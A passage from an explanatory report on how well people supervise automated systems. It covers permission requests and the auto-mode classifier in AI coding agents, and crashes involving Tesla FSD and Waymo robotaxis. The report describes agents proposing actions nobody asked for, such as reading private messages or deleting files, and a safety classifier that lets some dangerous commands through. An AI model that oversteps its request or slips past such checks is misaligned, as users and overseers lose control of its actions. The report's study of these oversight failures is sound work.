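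In his blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, which has the same title as the company's article, Willison (2026) agrees that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. He also points out that the classifier would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and asks for more independent confirmation of the company's wider safety claims.

### People can refuse more often

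An independent experiment found much higher refusal rates. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or permanently deleting an old work timesheet.

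People who had to approve every action blocked about 60% of the 7 unwanted ones. Several differences from the Claude Code study probably helped them. The requests described each action in plain language, the whole session took about 11 minutes, and more than a third of the actions were unwanted. Whether to refuse an action was also partly a matter of preference. For example, most people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, a mistake that posed little danger.

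In a second group, a language model allowed 8 harmless actions automatically and sent the person the other 10, including all 7 unwanted ones. This raised the share of requests that deserved a refusal from 39% to 70%. Participants still approved 46% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% in the first group. The groups had only 44 and 34 people, so the difference may be due to chance, but there is no sign that removing needless requests made people more careful.

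A third group set standing rules in advance for four kinds of action, such as spending money and deleting things. They could choose "allow", "ask" or "never", and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant then asked about an unwanted action, they approved it 67% of the time. Yan concludes that most people put off the decision.

### Who reads the requests

Surveys suggest that many developers don't read permission requests closely. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed others, 107 of whom answered questions about permissions. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster.

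Seventy-seven percent of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully than other requests. That is sensible, but it only works if the request makes the risk visible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

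Developers who carefully review the code an agent writes may still approve its actions without close review. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents and asked how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code, 61% often approved at least one type this way. The figure for other developers was 67%, which was not significantly higher. Reviewing the finished code can't replace checking the actions, because a command that deletes data may leave no trace in the code.

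Among developers who were aware of security or privacy problems involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who were not. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This may be because people who approve actions loosely run into more problems. Developers who gave their agents more freedom also tended to look less closely at the requests they still had to approve. The data are self-reported, and the sample wasn't representative.

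Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent has added or removed, were less likely to give approval without scrutiny for four of the seven types of action, including destructive commands and access to secrets.

### Confidence after the checks pass

People can also miss a mistake while actively looking at the agent's work. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 programmers each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a *silent defect*, an error that the automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality.

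Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects. In 79% of the failures with a confidence rating, they put their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Because the checks passed, participants had no prompt to look further, much as when a policy flags nothing.

Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it.

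Other tasks contained a defect that made the checks fail visibly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after one of these tasks, but only 1 of 11 when a single correct task came in between. The numbers are small and the tasks varied in difficulty, although the difference remained significant after Dissanayake and colleagues adjusted for difficulty. If the result holds more widely, a visible failure makes people more alert only briefly. The study concerned finished code rather than permission requests, but a person who has just approved dozens of harmless commands is in a similar position.

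### Interrupting instead of approving

Experienced users seem to move away from approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over a similar range of experience, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn is the work Claude does between starting and stopping.

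Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from checking every step in advance to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The higher interruption rate is consistent with that, but it could also be a side effect of no longer approving each action, since someone who does can reject a bad one and has less need to interrupt.

People said they stepped in mostly because of the direction the work was taking. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading the wrong way, while 34% did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. Claude Code users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow or doing too much (17%). In the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, people supervising robot arms likewise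 tended to step in when progress stalled.

Interrupting an agent works well when the person can undo what it has done, as they usually can. Only 0.8% of the actions that Anthropic sampled from other companies' agents appeared irreversible. An interruption is likely to come too late for those actions. A deletion, for example, can finish before anyone reads the line reporting it.

Auto mode is meant to stop such actions without asking the user to approve all the others. When the classifier blocks something, Claude usually finds another way or asks the user, and after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, auto mode switches back to manual approval. But if the classifier wrongly allows an action, the action goes ahead without a request for approval, and the supervisor, like the passenger, has to notice the mistake unprompted.

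Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. These reviewers know beforehand that the actions matter, whereas the testers came across one dangerous command without warning during routine work.

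## Missed and misjudged states on public roads

Most of the evidence so far comes from simulators, test tracks and laboratory tasks, but investigators in the United States have also documented failures on public roads. Some involved cars whose drivers were supposed to be watching, and others cars with no driver. In one case, the car stopped and sent a question to a person, who gave the wrong answer.

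### Cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must stay attentive and ready to take over. FSD relies only on cameras to perceive the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added a *degradation detection system*, software meant to detect when glare, airborne dust or the like impairs the cameras' view and to warn the driver.

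This detector can warn the driver without finding the danger itself. If low sun hides a stopped car from the cameras, no calculation from the image can reveal it, but the glare is visible there. A warning about the glare lets the driver know that FSD may be missing something.

The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), is investigating whether the detector misses such conditions or warns too late. In March 2026 it opened an engineering analysis covering an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026), the document that opened the analysis, lists nine crashes, in which one person died and one was injured. In the crashes NHTSA had reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed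 more crashes in similar conditions, and in each, FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

An alert just before a crash is of little use. A driver at 30 metres per second needs about 124 metres to react and stop, as calculated earlier, so the alert has to come at least 4.1 seconds before the car would reach a stationary vehicle. This assumes the driver knows what to do as soon as the alert sounds. In thick fog she may not see the stationary vehicle either, so she would have to brake without knowing why.

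Tesla began developing an update to the detector on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported a fatal crash from the previous November. Tesla concluded that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes, which suggests that the other six would have happened anyway. The count of crashes may be too low, because Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA is examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

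These findings are preliminary. NHTSA must conduct an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes*. The count of nine crashes also isn't enough to compare FSD with ordinary driving, because the comparison depends on how far people drove with FSD in poor visibility.

### What the regulator wants to know

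In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), with answers due by 12 August. Several concern quantities that determine whether a driver can step in.

| NHTSA asked for | What the answer could show |
| --- | --- |
| Any visibility conditions the system can't recognise | When drivers have to notice the problem without an alert |
| The time from the first sign of an obstruction to its recognition, and from detection to any alert | How much of the available time is gone before the driver hears anything |
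| The detector's thresholds, correct detections, misses and false alarms | How often it fails in each direction |
| Changes since April 2023 that reduced false detections and needless braking | Whether fewer false alarms meant more misses |
| Studies of drivers' reaction times with FSD | Whether the alerts leave enough time |

In the letter, NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and requests any tests of how the change affects safety. Drivers might find needless alerts less annoying without the chime, but a driver looking out of the side window could miss a silent yellow message.

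In its letter, NHTSA also lists 15 public statements about FSD and asks whether each implies more capability than the system has. In one, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". NHTSA says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. A driver who believed Musk's statement would have little reason to take over in fog, like the test-track drivers who watched their cars approach an obstacle and expected them to avoid it.

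NHTSA treats a failure to warn the driver "appropriately" as a possible safety defect. The letter cites no rule that sets how many seconds of warning a driver must get or whether an alert must make a sound. The UN regulation described earlier makes the driver responsible for watching.

### Drivers who were not watching

The best-known failure of a human supervisor in an automated car is older. On 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car that Uber was developing struck and killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road. A safety driver was in the car. The crash is among the completed cases in NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, so these findings are final. (The NTSB, or National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and recommends changes.)

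The board found in its final report that the software first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The software's designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was looking at her phone, and the board named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash.

The case closely resembles the crosswalk illustration that Huang and colleagues published the same year. It also shows how demanding their advice is for the supervisor, who must be looking at the road to recognise a state that the software has missed.

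A crash in October 2026 may have been similar. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), a Tesla drove into a freeway closure in Fairfield, California, marked with cones, flares and emergency lights. It hit a parked patrol car and seriously injured the two officers inside. The driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active, but the car's logs could settle it. If his account is right, the driver-monitoring software also failed, since it should have detected that he was asleep.

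### Cars that stopped for the bus and then drove on

Waymo runs robotaxis with nobody in the driver's seat. It describes its system as Level 4 on the SAE scale, which means that within certain areas or conditions the car must handle its own failures and stop safely without anyone taking over. *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), which the regulator NHTSA sent to Waymo, defines passengers as people who are not there to drive or supervise. Nobody on board is therefore responsible for noticing if the car misjudges a situation.

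NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how a Waymo car in Atlanta came out of a side street on 22 September 2025 and stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights. The car then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and past the extended stop arm.

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that two features of the software conflicted. The cars were designed not to get in the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes treated a car that was waiting for a bus as if it were blocking the bus, and drove the car on to clear the way.

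These cars had therefore recognised the bus and responded to it. Their error, which came a few moments after the correct response, is closer to a wrong action than to a missed state. A reviewer who saw a picture of the car stopping for a school bus would have approved of it without learning what the car did next. Examples recorded before August would also have misled the reviewer, because an update introduced the fault.

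Waymo installed a fix on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November, and linked 12 citations but no collisions to the fault. *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email sent to Waymo on 24 November, cites a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, that documented 19 incidents. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* reports that the district also told NHTSA that five incidents happened in November after Waymo said it had updated its software. The district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo refused, according to Shepardson (2026) in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*.

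More incidents followed in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* (2026) describes another on 25 March, when children were boarding. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an investigation of whether the fix had worked. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the investigation covers 2,895 vehicles and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March.

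The fix didn't eliminate the problem, but it may have reduced the rate of incidents. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the fix, and about twelve months then passed before the query. If the fix had done nothing and the cars had met buses at a steady rate, about 86% of incidents would have come after it. If only 60% did, the monthly rate fell by three-quarters. The published accounts don't give this share or the number of buses the cars met, so the change in the rate is unknown.

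Many of the buses carried cameras, and school districts, police and reporters uncovered many of the violations, which no supervisor was in a position to prevent. Their findings helped Waymo and the regulator find a fault, but came too late to change what the car did in each case.

### Closed lanes on the freeway

Waymo's cars have also driven onto closed roads. In June 2026, the company recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles because the software had not recognised some ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). Elliot Slade described a ride in May in which the car sped up in a construction zone, where he could see signs and lights, and police in the distance. He recognised the danger immediately and thought he was going to die, but as a passenger he had to wait for the car to leave the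 freeway.

Waymo paused freeway rides in May and resumed them in July. On 5 November, three of its driverless cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Kelety (2026) reports in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* that Waymo then suspended driverless freeway rides in every market where it offered them. Waymo said the construction-zone incidents had caused no injuries or collisions.

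To get the ban lifted, Waymo has to show that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. In the meantime, it has continued freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel, restoring the human supervision that driverless operation had removed. The specialists know which situations have gone wrong before, so they should find it easier to step in than a driver who has never seen the car make a mistake.

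When Waymo announced the school-bus recall, it said its cars had 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers, Axios reported. That is the company's own figure, but the difference is large. But injury-crash figures exclude cases where a car passes a school bus or enters a closed lane without hitting anyone, so the cars could be much safer than people overall and still handle these situations badly.

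A collision in January 2026 shows why it can also help not to rely on a person to step in. A nine-year-old girl in Santa Monica, California, ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. Waymo said that its car detected her immediately and braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before hitting her. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, she reported minor injuries.

Braking at 7 metres per second squared, a car would lose that much speed in about 3.6 metres. A supervisor who needed even 1 second to react would have travelled 7.6 metres before braking. If the girl was only a few metres away when she appeared, a human driver at the same speed would probably have hit her without slowing down. But a driver who had seen children near the school might have been going more slowly. Federal investigators are still examining the case.

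### "Is this a school bus with active signals?"

In the Austin incident on 12 January 2026, unlike in the earlier incidents, the car sent a request for help. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video.

Just before 8 a.m., a school bus stopped on a four-lane street with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law required drivers in both directions to wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three other vehicles then passed the bus on its own side of the road.

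The Waymo car sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" to a *remote assistant*, a person at another site who advises the car without driving it. Another vehicle passed the bus. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended. A vehicle behind it followed. There was no collision, and the weather was clear and dry.

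Huang and colleagues assume that the person correctly judges which states are critical, but the remote assistant in Austin did not. A passenger who makes that mistake while watching a car that has correctly stopped does nothing, and the car stays where it is. But a remote assistant's answer can change what the car does, and in Austin a wrong judgement led the car to abandon a cautious stop.

The car was stationary and could have waited until the bus drove off, so lack of time explains the mistake less well than it might on an open road. The wording of the question may have contributed, because it combined two questions. "No" could have meant that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals weren't active. The NTSB has not said what images the assistant saw or why the answer was wrong.

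Five human drivers also passed the bus, so the assistant was not alone in judging the situation poorly. Some of the drivers may have known the rule and ignored it. A policy trained to imitate them would also have learned to pass the bus.

### How much weight an answer deserves

A car could treat an assistant's answer as evidence to combine with its own. Let p be the car's estimate, before it asks, that the signals are active. Let e be the chance that the assistant answers "No" when they are active, and f the chance of "Yes" when they are not. By Bayes' rule, after a "No",

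chance that the signals are active = p · e / [p · e + (1 − p) · (1 − f)]

Suppose that the assistant is wrong 5% of the time in each direction. These are invented figures, since nobody has published real ones.

| Car's estimate before asking | After one "No" | After two independent "No" answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 5% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 32% | 2.4% |
| 99% | 84% | 21.5% |

If driving past active signals is 100 times as bad as waiting needlessly, the car should move only when the chance that the signals are active is below 1%. A single "No" isn't enough in any of these cases, and two are enough only when the initial chance was 50%.

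The last column is also optimistic, because two assistants watching the same unclear video could easily make the same mistake, just as the Claude Code testers and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. Adding a second camera angle might help more than adding a second assistant.

Waymo says its software can already reject an assistant's suggestion, and every company that answered Senator Edward J. Markey's questions for his office's report on remote assistance at seven firms said the same of its own. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, the report, argues that the Austin case casts doubt on this assurance. The safeguard did fail there, but one failure doesn't show how often the cars reject bad advice. The software may also have been uncertain about the bus, in which case it had little basis for overruling the assistant.

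### Few rules for remote assistants

Markey's report found no federal standards for remote assistance, so companies decide for themselves what qualifications assistants need and how much connection delay is acceptable. Companies disclosed average one-way delays of roughly 100 to 300 milliseconds. Several firms said their cars are often designed to reach a safe state, typically by pulling over, if they can't communicate with an assistant in time.

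Half of Waymo's assistants work overseas, where they need a local driving licence rather than a US one. The report includes two possible explanations for the Austin case: the assistant may not have had a US licence, or a slow connection may have delivered outdated information. Neither seems especially likely. The assistant was in Michigan, and Waymo's average delay for assistants in the United States was 150 milliseconds, far too short for a stopped bus to change its signals unnoticed. The delay on that call could still have been much longer than average.

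Workload could also matter. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). With about 3,000 cars on the road at once, each assistant would cover about 43. If every car sent one request an hour, each assistant would receive one about every 84 seconds. The true rate could be far lower, and no source links workload to the Austin mistake.

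Federal investigators have not yet determined the cause. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months, which puts it in 2027 at the earliest. The NTSB plans to issue safety recommendations. NHTSA has separately asked Waymo what criteria the software or an assistant uses to decide that a car may pass a stopped school bus.

Measuring the assistants' reliability would require knowing how many questions they answer and what share they get wrong, not just those criteria. All seven companies refused to tell Markey's office how often their assistants step in.
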